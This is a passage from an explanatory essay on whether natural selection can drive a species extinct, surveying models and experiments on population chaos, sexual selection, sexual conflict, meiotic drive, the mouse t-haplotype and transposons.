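When *s* is just above 19.63, a population can fluctuate for some time before a peak is high enough to cause a fatal crash. Whether a mixed population survives depends on its average *s*, so types that could have survived on their own die along with the faster-growing ones.

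The environment gets worse throughout, as it must under the pessimisation principle. In a population with *s* = 15, a type with *s* = 10 would shrink by a third per generation on average, although it could live well on its own. Selection has left the type that copes best with the booms and crashes, and that type also makes them more extreme.

Fast growth has no downside in this model, and the result probably depends on that. Gyllenberg and colleagues studied a related population, without an Allee effect, in which selection maximizes ln(*a*)/*b*. Here *a* is the number of offspring per individual in good times, and *b* measures how badly the type suffers in bad times. If a higher *a* comes with a higher *b*, as seems likely in real organisms, optimizing selection generally leads away from chaos and ends at a steady population size.

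### What an observer would see beforehand

The warning signs differ between the two routes to extinction. On the route where a stable state meets an unstable one, population density falls gradually before the crash. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that conservation managers pay attention to a decline whatever its cause, so they might intervene in time.

When a population dies out during a cycle or chaos, such a decline is not a reliable warning. In the growth-rate model, a manager counting the animals would at first see them increase. The warning sign is that the fluctuations grow larger and may change their rhythm. These fluctuations are also dangerous because they repeatedly reduce the population to low numbers, at which bad luck can wipe it out.

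The models differ in how much warning fluctuations give before extinction. In the growth-rate model, *s* nearly triples between the first fluctuations and extinction. In the harvesting model, harvesting intensity increases by less than 1% between the first cycles and the last, so an observer could easily miss them. Fluctuations are also ambiguous evidence, because many populations in these models fluctuate without being close to extinction.

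### Is natural selection an optimizer?

In one sense, it clearly can. Selection can be called a *blind optimizer*, a process that reliably favours some variants over others by a criterion, without representing goals or foreseeing results. Selection's criterion is reproduction relative to current rivals. Biologists and philosophers disagree about the stronger claim that selection tends to make organisms or populations better adapted overall.

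In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher seemed to prove that natural selection can't lower a population's average fitness. His fundamental theorem of natural selection states that average fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the amount of heritable variation in reproductive success. A variance can't be negative, yet average fitness falls in many models. Price (1972) resolved the conflict by arguing that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection, and not the part due to changes in the environment.

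The forest from the opening section illustrates the division. A mutant of 11 metres produces 6 units of seed more than its 10-metre neighbours. If its type took over while each tree kept the light it would get among 10-metre trees, the average would rise by 6. But the taller neighbours cost each tree 10 units, so the average actually falls by 4. The theorem describes the gain of 6 and leaves out the loss of 10. (Strictly, it applies to the change at a single moment, whereas these figures cover a whole replacement.)

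Fisher knew that something must offset the gains, since no population can grow faster and faster forever, and he wrote of a "deterioration" of the environment. Grafen points out in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that Fisher embedded the theorem in a larger model with terms for deterioration and density. Dieckmann and Ferrière observe that Fisher listed the causes of deterioration as mutations and changes in geology, climate and other organisms. But he does not appear to have considered that the population's own evolution could be the cause, as it is in the forest.

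The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's fundamental theorem shows what selection would do in a constant environment. This "environment" has to include the other genes in the population, because a gene's effect often depends on which genes accompany it. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects that this makes the claim empty, because wherever such interactions matter, selection changes the mix of genes and so can never act in a constant environment. Okasha later concluded, in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2018), that the theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimizes, and that comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

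Birch separates claims about the average fitness of a population from claims about individuals. The claims about averages fail even in some models where each combination of genes has a fixed fitness, because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations. One claim about individuals holds up better, namely that when a population stops evolving, each organism often has the best trait available to it, given what the others are doing. An example is a forest whose trees have stopped evolving to be taller.

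This also explains why biologists who treat organisms as optimizers often make good predictions. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that researchers who measure a species' environment can work out which trait would do best there, and they often find that trait. But the method takes the environment as given, so it is of little use for predicting how a species will respond to a new fishing regime or to global warming, because the evolving population will help create its future environment. For the same reason, an observer who finds well-designed animals in a habitat learns little about whether their further evolution is safe.

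Bourrat (2020) defends the stronger claim in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*. He argues that complex structures would be a mystery if selection didn't generally improve organisms. Within a local population, he says, an individual's success depends on who its neighbours are, but these differences average out across very many populations, so a type's overall fitness is nearly constant. Selection can then raise average fitness over long periods. This may well help to explain how complex organs evolve, but constant relative fitness doesn't keep a population alive. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's second model, the faster-growing type has exactly the same relative advantage in every generation, even while the population is dying out.

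## Can sexual selection drive a species extinct?

Sexual selection is selection through competition for mates. It gives stags their antlers and peacocks their trains, and much of it is competition for a fixed number of matings. If every stag grows larger antlers, the stags as a group get no more matings, as *The stagnation paradox* points out about elk, but each stag has to grow and carry more bone. The forest in the opening section had the same problem, with trees competing for sunlight instead of mates. Whether this waste endangers the species depends largely on whether it falls on males or females.

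### How a preference runs away

R. A. Fisher explained how a mating preference can exaggerate a trait far beyond its usefulness. Suppose the males of a bird species vary in tail length and some females prefer longer tails, perhaps because longer-tailed males at first fly slightly better. These females mate with long-tailed males, and their young tend to inherit both the genes for a long tail, which show in sons, and the genes for the preference, which show in daughters. After a few generations, a bird with one kind of gene is more likely than average to carry the other. Long-tailed males win more mates, so the genes for long tails spread, and the preference genes spread with them. Long tails then bring an even greater mating advantage, because more females prefer them. Fisher expected the process to speed up until the tail's harm to survival outweighed the extra matings.

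The American biologist Russell Lande put this *runaway sexual selection* into equations in 1981. In a simplified version, *z* is the average tail length, counted from the length that is best for survival, and *y* is the strength of the average female's preference. The net selection on males is

*β* = *y* − *z*/*w*

where *w* is large if a long tail does little harm. Each generation, tail length changes by ½*Gβ* and the preference by ½*Bβ*. *G* is the genetic variance in tail length, and *B* measures how closely the genes for tail and preference go together. The halves appear because selection acts on males only. Choosing a mate costs a female nothing in this model, so no selection acts on the preference itself. It changes only because of its genetic link with the tail.

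Evolution stops when *β* is zero, which happens whenever *z* = *wy*. The equilibria therefore form a line, and any tail length can persist if the preference matches it. Separate populations of one species can drift along the line and end up with quite different ornaments.

The line can be stable or unstable. Let *w* be 10, so that a preference of 1 balances a tail of 10 centimetres, and suppose that chance raises the preference to 1.1. Tails begin to lengthen. If each added centimetre brings 0.05 of extra preference with it, tails stop lengthening at 12 centimetres, where the preference is 1.2. But if each centimetre brings 0.15, tails keep lengthening. Only 0.1 of extra preference is needed to balance each added centimetre, so selection for longer tails grows stronger as they lengthen. In general, the line is unstable when *B*/*G*, the extra preference that comes with each centimetre, is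 greater than 1/*w*.

Mark Kirkpatrick found a similar line in 1982 in a model with only two variants of each gene. As an illustration, suppose that the long-tailed variant lowers a male's survival by 20%, and that choosy females are three times as likely to mate with a given long-tailed male as with a given short-tailed one. Long tails then disappear if fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy and take over completely if more than 30% are. If 20% are choosy, about 43% of newly hatched males have the long-tailed variant. (The line is fragile. If choosing costs females even a little, selection acts against the preference itself and the line disappears.)

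A trait that shortens its bearers' lives can therefore spread through a whole population. But neither model includes the number of birds, so they don't show whether the trait harms the species.

### When only males pay

Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, argued that a species should not go extinct in this way in a constant environment, as long as only males bear the cost. Suppose that a male with large antlers gets *M* mates a year and lives for *L* years, while a male with small antlers gets *m* mates a year and lives for *l* years. Selection favours large antlers only if *ML* is greater than *ml*, or

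*M*/*m* > *l*/*L*

If large antlers cut a male's life to a tenth of its usual length, he needs more than ten times as many mates a year to leave more offspring than other males, or more than a hundred times as many if they cut it to a hundredth.

One male can fertilise many females, so the population fails only when males are so scarce that many females stay unmated. At that point, a small-antlered male who survives meets plenty of females and almost no competitors, so small antlers are no longer a disadvantage and selection reduces antler size. The rare large-antlered survivor could prevent this only by keeping every female in the population to himself, which Kokko and Brooks consider unlikely. The reasoning is close to the proof that a gradual decline is safe, since here too the harmful trait helps its bearer only while there are rivals to beat.

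Heavy losses among males can even help a population. Under the definition in the review *Do males matter*, males matter to a population if its growth at a given density of females depends on how many males there are. One way males can affect growth is by eating food that females would otherwise eat. Kokko and Brooks modelled deer on an island where males eat 50% more than females. With their parameter values, the island would support about 279 deer of each sex if males ate no more than females and died at the same rate. The males' larger appetite reduces that to about 223 of each. If males also die at three times the female rate, the island supports about 372 females and 124 males, because having fewer males leaves more grass.

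The argument depends on a constant environment. Kokko and Brooks also considered large antlers that are an advantage in ordinary years but fatal in a catastrophic one. If a catastrophe strikes after every male has come to have large antlers, no male survives and the species goes extinct. In their example, a successful large-antlered mutant appears about once a century, and its descendants need 500 years to take over. When catastrophes come every 20 years on average, the chance of 500 undisturbed years is about one in 70 billion, so the vulnerable type practically never takes over. When they come every 10,000 years, it nearly always has time to take over, and the first catastrophe usually drives the species extinct. Selection adapts a population only to dangers that recur often enough to select against the vulnerable type.

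*Investigating Climate Change and Reproduction* describes a milder version of this risk, found in a model by Tanaka. When the environment changes quickly, a burdensome ornament no longer suits it, and females' preference is slow to shift to the ornament's new best value. The harm to the population increases sharply for a time, which may raise the risk of extinction.

### The case of the Irish elk

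The Irish elk (*Megaloceros giganteus*) is the most famous species that sexual selection supposedly drove extinct. Males of this giant deer grew antlers weighing up to 40 kilograms, the largest of any known deer. In the popular story, which Kokko and Brooks recount, the antlers evolved to be so large that stags could not lift their heads or kept getting caught in branches.

Kokko and Brooks's argument implies that antlers too heavy to lift are very unlikely to have driven a deer species extinct. A stag that could not lift his head would have fathered few calves, and stags with smaller antlers would have replaced him long before the females ran out of mates.

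Palaeontologists have proposed more plausible explanations. Stephen Jay Gould suggested in 1974 that the antlers became too heavy a burden when the climate and vegetation changed. In 1999, Ron Moen and colleagues estimated the energy needed to grow them and suggested that the species could not evolve smaller ones fast enough when the climate changed about 10,600 years ago. If so, sexual selection had left the elk vulnerable, but they died out because they evolved too slowly, which is the reverse of evolutionary suicide.

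But in 2004, Anthony Stuart and colleagues reported radiocarbon dates showing that the species survived in western Siberia until about 7,700 years ago, thousands of years after the cold spell. The cold may explain why the elk vanished from Ireland, but it can't explain the extinction of the whole species.

Kokko and Brooks did raise the possibility, half in jest, that hungry stags growing enormous antlers might have eaten the grass that the females needed. Their general argument would not apply in that case, because the antlers would harm animals other than the ones that gained from them.

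### When females pay

*Sexual conflict* occurs when a trait that raises one sex's reproductive success lowers the other's. Sometimes a single gene has opposite effects in the two sexes. In other cases, one sex behaves in a way that harms the other. For example, a male water strider clings to a female to guard her, which makes it harder for her to feed.

Kokko and Brooks worked through an example of the first kind. An allele (a variant of a gene) called A makes a male five times as successful at mating, but a female who carries it has 70% fewer offspring. They chose extreme values for illustration and, for simplicity, gave each animal one copy of the gene, inherited from either parent with equal probability.

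The A allele spreads quickly while it is rare, because nearly all the males that A males compete with lack it. As it becomes common, A males increasingly compete with each other and their advantage shrinks. The allele settles at 59% of the population. At that point, A fathers sire about 88% of all offspring, while A mothers bear only about 30%. These average 59%, so the allele's share stays the same each generation.

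What happens to the population depends on how many daughters an unaffected female bears:

- If she bears 1.75, an A female bears 0.525. The average is 0.41 × 1.75 + 0.59 × 0.525, or about 1.027, so the population grows by 2.7% a generation.
- If she bears 1.65, the average is about 0.969, and the population shrinks by about 3% a generation. Only about 4% of it is left after 100 generations.

Without the allele, the second population would have grown by 65% a generation. Selection makes it shrink instead, and keeps the allele at 59% as the numbers fall. A milder conflict can be just as dangerous. If A raises male success by half and lowers female fecundity by a tenth, it spreads to every member of the population, which then shrinks unless unaffected females would have borne at least 1.11 daughters each on average.

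The mechanism that protects the deer is missing here. A shrinking population still has about as many males per female as before, so males compete just as intensely. This changes only when very few animals are left, as with the sexually transmitted infections that Boldin and Kisdi modelled.

The model leaves out the fact that a shrinking population becomes less crowded, which usually slows its decline. The population would die out only if the figure of 1.65 daughters held even when food was plentiful. A species whose females can multiply quickly in good conditions could carry a very harmful allele and survive in smaller numbers.

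There is good evidence that this kind of conflict lowers reproduction. In an experiment that Kokko and Brooks describe, Holland and Rice (1999) forced fruit flies to be monogamous for 47 generations, which removed most of the benefit a male could get from harming his mate. These flies evolved a higher net reproductive rate than flies whose males still had to compete.

Sexual conflict may also occur in plants. In Vamosi and Otto's model of insect-pollinated plants with separate sexes, males evolve showier flowers than females while pollinators are common. If pollinators then become scarce, the few that remain visit mainly the male flowers, and female plants set little seed. Vamosi and Otto speculated that most plants with separate sexes rely on wind for pollination because insect-pollinated ones died out this way. The pattern could have other explanations, and extinct species of this kind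 would be hard to identify.

Kokko and Brooks said they did not know why sexual conflict doesn't destroy species more often. Females may evolve defences quickly enough to prevent this.

### The Trojan gene

In 1999, William Muir and Richard Howard of Purdue University described how genetically modified fish that escape from a farm could drive a wild population extinct. They worked with medaka, small Japanese fish, some of which carried an added growth-hormone gene. Purdue News' *Transgenic fish could threaten wild populations* (2000) reports that about 30% fewer of the modified fish survived to three days of age and that large males had a fourfold advantage in mating. Muir and Howard based their prediction on these two measurements.

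Muir and Howard put these values into a computer model. A few modified males enter a wild population and get most of the matings because they are larger. As the gene spreads, more of the young inherit it, and those young survive poorly. With these values, the wild population could go extinct within 40 generations. Muir and Howard called this the "Trojan gene hypothesis" because the gene enters the population through an attractive male and does its damage afterwards.

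No fish population died out in this study. The estimate of the mating advantage came from observations of large *unmodified* males, and Muir warned that the model assumed a steady environment and that other genes could cancel the effect. Most fish also produce far more young than their habitat can support, so losing 30% of them at three days old may leave the number of adults almost unchanged.

In *Full life-cycle assessment of gene flow consistent with fitness differences*, Pennington, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2010) tested whether such a gene would spread in living populations, using two lines of modified medaka that Muir had produced. They kept wild-type fish in large tanks with places to hide and added modified fish to six of them. In the first experiment, each of these six tanks started with 353 wild-type and 20 modified fish. After six months, the modified fish had disappeared from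 three tanks, become rarer in one and slightly more common in two. The second experiment started with 477 wild-type and 40 modified fish per tank and ran for 19 months, or roughly nine generations. At the end, five tanks had no modified fish and the sixth had one among 49 fish.

The mating trials suggest why. When one male of each type competed for a female, the wild-type male was her only mate about twice as often as the modified male was. The figures were 53% and 27% of matings for one line, and 37% and 18% for the other. Both males took part in the remaining matings.

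The result counts against the prediction but does not refute the mechanism. The modified fish did not stay larger than the wild type as they aged, and they came from a different strain, which may have made them worse competitors for other reasons. A bacterial infection also shrank the populations in every tank, including those with no modified fish. The experiment does show that a gene for fast growth doesn't automatically bring the mating advantage that the hypothesis depends on.

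Other fish give further reasons for doubt. Carp spawn in groups, and paternity tests on 1,138 young carp, reported in *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations*, showed that males of all sizes fathered offspring, whether modified or not. In some salmon, small "sneaker" males fertilise eggs without having to win a contest. Howard told Science News, in *Fishy alpha males*, that these sneakers should stop a Trojan gene. He was less sure what modified salmon would do, because males normally become sneakers by growing fast early in life.

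### Males that injure females

The common lizard provides the clearest experimental example of male competition severely harming a population. Males bite females during mating. In *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005) set up 12 enclosures of 10 by 10 metres in a French meadow. Six held 14 adult males and 4 adult females, and the other six held 4 adult males and 14 adult females. Each enclosure also held about 55 younger lizards.

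| After one year | More males at the start | More females at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Population (about 73 at the start) | 35 | 118 |
| Males as a share of all lizards | 81% (from 56.5%) | 43% (from 42%) |
| Mating scars per female | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Share of a female's back injured | 16% | 6% |

The surplus males survived as well as males elsewhere, but yearling and adult females died at a much higher rate, and the surviving females had about two fewer young each. Biologists had generally expected the more common sex to suffer most, since its members compete with each other, and this would bring the ratio back towards normal. The extra female deaths came after hibernation, in the mating season, and the females had grown as well as others beforehand, so Le Galliard and colleagues blamed aggression more than competition for food.

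Each female that dies leaves more males for each surviving female, which leads to more biting and more deaths. Le Galliard and colleagues simulated an isolated population over the longer term. When the simulation included male aggression, the risk of extinction rose about ten times as fast as in a model that ignored the difference between the sexes. With two sexes but no aggression, it rose about twice as fast.

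However, the researchers created the surplus of males themselves, and no population died out during the experiment. The experiment shows how a trait that sexual selection probably produced can become deadly once the sex ratio is disturbed, but not whether selection would cause the disturbance. In the mountain population these lizards came from, only about 18% of adults are male on average, largely because males die younger there.

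Something similar seems to be happening to wild Greek tortoises on Golem Grad, an island in North Macedonia. *Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* describes it as the first documented case in the wild of a coercive mating system driving a population towards extinction. According to Particle.news' *Male-Biased Tortoise Island Faces Loss of Last Female by 2083, Study Warns*, there are up to 19 males for each adult female. Males ram and bite females and stab them with a spur on the tail, and about three quarters of females have genital injuries. Some females retreat to the cliff edges, and the researchers found one dead below a cliff. The population still survives, and the loss of the last female by 2083 is a projection. A surplus of males can also have causes that have little to do with selection. In many reptiles, for example, nest temperature determines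 the sex of the young.

Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, changed the kind of males in a population instead of their number. Males of the soil mite *Sancassania berlesei* come in two forms. Fighters use a thickened pair of legs to kill rivals, and sometimes females, while scramblers are unarmed. The researchers kept 16 populations and, from day 58, repeatedly replaced males so that some populations had fighters and the others had only scramblers. Populations with fighters were about 52% smaller on average, and the number of females in them fell as soon as fighters were added.

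On day 82, Pandey and colleagues heated all the mites to 40°C for 90 hours. Among the larger populations, those with fighters lost about 40% of their adults and those with scramblers less than 1%. (Small populations lost about 42%, whichever kind of male they had.) Twelve days later, the fighter populations had not returned to their earlier size, but the scrambler populations generally had.

No population went extinct, and there were signs that reduced crowding partly offset the harm. Females from fighter populations laid about twice as many eggs as the others, probably because fewer mites shared the food. The imported fighters were better fed and larger than those that would have developed in the vials, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm fighters normally do.

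### Does competition for mates also protect a species?

Sexual selection can improve a population as well as harm it. Many harmful mutations make a male weaker or slower and therefore less likely to mate. Competition between males can then remove these mutations with little harm to the population, since the remaining males can fertilise all the females. Daughters inherit the better genes and bear more surviving young.

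Alyson Lumley and colleagues tested this with flour beetles in a 2015 study. For six to seven years, they bred beetles under strong or weak competition for mates. In one comparison, populations had either 90 males and 10 females or 10 males and 90 females. In the other, each female had either five mates or only one. They then mated brothers with sisters for generations, which exposes harmful mutations that are normally hidden. No family with a history of weak competition survived past the tenth generation, while some with a history of strong competition were still alive after the twentieth.

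This is direct evidence about extinction, but only under inbreeding. Inbreeding tests how many harmful mutations a family carries, and competition for mates is especially good at removing those. Inbreeding doesn't test what happens when males injure females, and the benefit of competition may not extend to genes with opposite effects in the two sexes. *Male-benefit sexually antagonistic genotypes show elevated vulnerability to inbreeding* found that genotypes that are good for males and bad for females suffer more from inbreeding than genotypes with the reverse effects. Where sexual selection favours these male-benefit genotypes, it could make a small population more fragile.

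Fossils of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with two-part shells, point in the opposite direction from the beetle evidence. In one large group of ostracods, males have longer shells than females, apparently to make room for copulatory organs that can take up a third of the body. Fernandes Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*, examined living species to check that shell shape reflects how much males invest in these organs. In 2018, several of the same researchers used shell shape to estimate male investment in 93 species from the Late Cretaceous of Mississippi. The species with the highest male investment had estimated extinction rates about ten times those of the species with the lowest.

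A tenfold difference is large, and fossils record actual extinctions. But the finding is a correlation across species and doesn't show what killed them. The environment changed many times over millions of years, so the result fits the idea that heavy investment by males leaves a species less able to cope with change. It is weaker evidence that selection destroyed any of these species in a stable environment.

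Comparisons between living species have given mixed results. Kokko and Brooks cite one study which found that introduced bird species failed more often on Oahu and Tahiti if their males were brightly coloured, and another which found no relation between differences in plumage and recent changes in European bird numbers. *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk* reports a link within one family, but cites Morrow and Pitcher, who found none across birds as a whole. A model by Martínez-Ruiz and Knell, described in the swallow paper, may explain why the results differ. In the model, sexual selection can raise or lower the risk of extinction depending on fecundity, the kind of environmental change and whether males in poor condition grow smaller ornaments.

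Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman (2019) give the broadest summary of the experiments in *Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness*. They combined 459 results from 65 studies in which researchers strengthened, weakened or removed competition between males and let the populations evolve. On average, sexual selection improved the traits measured by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Females benefited more than males, and gained most in populations that evolved under stress, such as on an unfamiliar food. Immunity was a clear exception and got worse.

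For traits directly tied to a population's survival, such as the number of offspring and the extinction rate, the average benefit was about half as large (0.13 standard deviations), and under one of the two statistical methods it was not clearly different from zero. Small studies that found large benefits were also overrepresented, which suggests that some unfavourable results were never published.

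On balance, the experiments suggest that sexual selection usually does populations more good than harm. But they mostly measure how generations of competition change the genes, while the lizard and mite experiments measure the harm aggressive males do to the animals around them. Pandey and colleagues suspect that this harm can largely cancel the benefit of better genes. The danger appears greatest where males gain by injuring females and the population is already small or under stress. No experiment has followed a harmful male trait from its first appearance, through its spread, to the extinction of the population.

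## Can selection among genes or cells destroy the organisms that carry them?

An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its young. A version therefore has no advantage over the other unless it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. *Selfish genetic elements* are stretches of DNA that get into more than the usual share of the young, a bias biologists call *drive*. They can spread even while they harm their carriers.

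Suppose that carriers of a rare gene have 1 − *c* times as many young as other animals, and that a fraction *k* of those young inherit it. In a population of steady size, each animal is a parent of two young on average, so the number of carriers multiplies every generation by

2*k*(1 − *c*)

For an ordinary gene, *k* is one half, and the gene declines if it reduces its carriers' number of young at all. If *k* is 0.9, the gene spreads even when it reduces that number by up to 44%. If the bias works only in males, the limit is about 29%.

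The review *Selfish genetic elements* credits Sergey Gershenson with pointing out, as early as 1928, that such an element could drive a species extinct.

### A chromosome that produces only sons

In mammals and many insects, a sperm with an X chromosome produces a daughter and a sperm with a Y produces a son. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), the British biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a mutant Y whose sperm always reach the egg first. A male with this Y fathers only sons, and all of them inherit it.

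Hamilton assumed that animals mate at random and that each mated female bears two young. A female who mates with a normal male then has one son and one daughter, while a female who mates with a mutant has two mutant sons. The ratio of mutant to normal males therefore doubles every generation. Starting from 1,000 females and 1,000 males, one of them a mutant, the expected numbers are as follows:

| Generation | Females | Males | Males with the driving Y |
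|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 970 | 1,001 | 3% |
| 8 | 783 | 983 | 20% |
| 10 | 412 | 834 | 51% |
| 12 | 67 | 340 | 80% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 25 | 94% |
| 15 | 0.08 | 3 | 97% |

For the first five generations hardly anything changes. Ten generations later there are no females left.

Selection usually corrects a skewed sex ratio, because parents who bear the scarcer sex have more grandchildren. But a Y chromosome never passes through a daughter, so the extra grandchildren that daughters produce don't help it spread. The shortage of females also hurts normal males as much as mutants. The driving Y outcompetes the X inside each male, and it keeps this advantage however few animals remain. In the body-size models, by contrast, a harmful trait loses its advantage as rivals become scarcer, which is why a gradual decline is safe there.

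Unlike genes on the Y, genes on the other chromosomes benefit from daughters. Hamilton pointed out that a mutation on one of these chromosomes would therefore spread if it silenced the driving Y, slowing the Y's advance and hiding its effect. He suggested that such silencing in the past might help to explain why Y chromosomes have so few active genes. Mating only with neighbours also protects a population, because the driving Y wipes out its own neighbourhood and normal animals from elsewhere move into the empty space.

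A driving X spreads about a third as fast, and at first the population grows because there are more females to bear young. Eventually males become too scarce to fertilise them all. In Hamilton's example, where each male can fertilise only two females, some females go unmated from generation 27.

Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, repeated this calculation for weaker drivers. The population died out if more than 75% of a male's working sperm carried the X, and survived if the share was lower. The calculation assumed that a male's two mates bear four young between them, so at least one of the four must be a son to replace him. Other assumptions about mating and litter size gave higher thresholds.

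Meng and Yamashita also studied *Stellate*, a fruit fly gene on the X that kills sperm carrying a Y. When a sperm-forming cell first divides, the gene's protein tends to go with the Y. At the second division, the protein usually ends up in only one of the two cells, so about half of the Y sperm survive. On average, 73% of the surviving sperm carried the X, just below the threshold, although individual measurements ranged from 56% to 82%.

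### Driving chromosomes in cages and in the wild

Caged populations of flies have died out much as Hamilton predicted. In *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems. I*, Lyttle (1977) joined a known driver from another fruit fly chromosome to the Y, so that males with the combination fathered only sons. When these males competed with ordinary laboratory flies in cages, they generally had two to four times the fitness of normal males, and most of the populations ran out of females within about seven generations. The method worked less well against flies from wild populations that already had suppressor genes.

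Caged populations could also evolve ways to survive drive. In *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3* (1981), Lyttle reported that they usually accumulated suppressors gradually, but that one population recovered more quickly through flies with an extra sex chromosome. In fruit flies, an animal with two X chromosomes and a Y is female. About 4% of her eggs contain both X chromosomes, and such an egg becomes a daughter even when a Y sperm fertilises it. In Lyttle's simulations, a population with enough of these females settled at about 60% males. Strong drive, however, could destroy a simulated population before suppressors built up.

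Evidence from wild flies is mixed. According to *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, a *Drosophila neotestacea* population in Washington State crashed after a driving X chromosome left only females. But a driving X in a related species, *D. pseudoobscura*, seems to have remained stable for at least 80 years. *Ancient gene drives* reports that it reaches a frequency of about 30% near the US-Mexico border, becomes rarer towards Canada, and shows no sign of suppression.

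### The mouse *t*-haplotype

Yudkowsky's essay illustrates extinction by drive with mice whose male sex chromosome makes them father only sons. The best-known mouse driver, the *t*-haplotype, is a large block of genes on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome, so it passes to sons and daughters alike. In a male with one copy, it badly impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports that about 90% of his young inherit it. Females with one copy pass it to about half their young. Embryos with two copies usually die in the womb, so a female carrier who mates only with a male carrier loses about 40% of her litter.

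These deaths also limit the spread of the *t*-haplotype. In a large population that mates at random, it should in theory spread until two thirds of mice carry one copy. At that point a third of eggs and 60% of sperm have it, so a fifth of all embryos inherit two copies and die. A species that bears far more young than its habitat can feed could survive this heavy loss.

Small groups may be at greater risk. Males that inherit two different variants of the *t*-haplotype may survive but are sterile, so a small group could run out of fertile males. *Selfish migrants* recounts that Lewontin suggested groups carrying the *t*-haplotype often die out, which would help keep it rare.

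The t haplotype in house mice is certainly rarer than the simple theory predicts. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a 2026 review, puts the share of carriers at 0 to about 30%. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) note in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* that genes that suppress the drive, the obvious explanation, appear to be rare in wild mice. They also ruled out inbreeding and division into small groups as explanations in the population they followed in a barn near Zurich.

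They favoured an explanation based on the mating habits of female mice. A male carrier disables many of his own sperm. This doesn't matter if he is a female's only mate, but it puts him at a disadvantage if she also mates with a normal male. In laboratory trials that the 2020 paper cites, carriers competing with a normal male fathered only about 11% of the young.

In the barn, 47% of 682 litters had more than one father. Allowing for matings that left no young, Manser and colleagues estimated that females mated with several males about 61% of the time. Only 11.8% of newborn mice carried the *t*-haplotype, and the share was falling. Their model predicted that the haplotype would disappear if the rate of multiple mating was above 58%. Given the margins of error, 61% is too close to 58% to make its disappearance certain, but the model accounts well for the decline.

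The researchers expected the loss of embryos to select for multiple mating in females, but they found no sign of this. The protection may therefore be a by-product of how mice already behave. Multiple mating was also more common when the barn was crowded, so a sparse population might have less of it.

### DNA that copies itself too fast

*Transposons* are stretches of DNA that insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. They and their remnants make up most of human DNA. New copies can break genes, so they tend to harm the host. Older theory assumed that each transposon copies itself at a fixed rate, and that transposons don't overrun the genome because selection removes the hosts with the most copies. In *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026) let the copying rate evolve as well.

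They found that the outcome depends on whether transposons share their copying machinery. DNA transposons produce an enzyme that can move any member of the same family in the genome. LINEs, which are common in mammals, produce an enzyme that usually attaches to the RNA it was made from, so each element mostly copies itself.

Davies and colleagues explain the difference with Hamilton's rule, which Hamilton devised to explain altruism between relatives. Selection favours a slightly higher copying rate if

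*rB* > *C*

where *r* is the chance that the extra copy is a copy of the transposon responsible, *B* is the number of extra copies and *C* is the cost to that transposon of harming its host. Take one extra copy, so that *B* is 1. When copying and selection balance, each additional transposon lowers the host's fitness by a fraction equal to the copying rate *u*. Sex reshuffles the genome, so the extra copy stays with its parent for only two generations on average, and *C* is about 2*u*.

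If the genome contains *n* transposons that share their machinery, *r* is 1/*n*, and selection stops favouring faster copying when *u* reaches 1/(2*n*). With 50 transposons, this threshold is one new copy per transposon every 100 generations. Some transposons then contribute nothing and are copied with machinery the others produce. In one simulation, 9% of the transposons had stopped producing the enzyme.

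If each transposon copies only itself, *r* is 1 and the limit is half a new copy per transposon per generation, however many transposons there are. At that limit, fifty transposons would add 25 copies to the genome every generation. In the simulations, faster copiers repeatedly replaced slower ones until the host population died out, except when the researchers assumed that the harm to hosts was extremely high. Sex makes this possible because it soon separates a fast copier from its extra copies, so hosts throughout the population share the damage.

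Davies and colleagues then looked for something that would prevent the extinction:

- **Harm to the host.** They estimated the known costs of transposons, from broken genes to wasted energy. They had to multiply the combined costs by about 200 to save the hosts.
- **Parasites of transposons.** Some shorter elements hijack the machinery of LINEs. These saved the hosts only if they captured the enzyme more than 95% of the time when both kinds of RNA were present. In humans, only about half of the new insertions made by the main LINE's machinery come from its chief parasite.
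- **Blocking transcription.** A cell can stop a transposon's DNA from being read into RNA. In the model, transposons responded by becoming more active and hosts by suppressing them harder, until the cost of suppression killed off the hosts.
- **Destroying the RNA or protein afterwards.** This was the only method that led to a lasting balance.

Destroying a transposon's RNA and protein limits its copying because the transposon then has to make far more of both for each successful copy, which drains the host. Eventually, copying faster harms the transposon more than it helps.

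There is good evidence that animals depend on such defences. Mice that lack the main one cannot make sperm, because transposons multiply out of control in their sperm-producing cells. The model's prediction about whole populations is harder to test. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the chemical limits that must eventually cap copying rates.

### An engineered gene that eliminated caged mosquitoes

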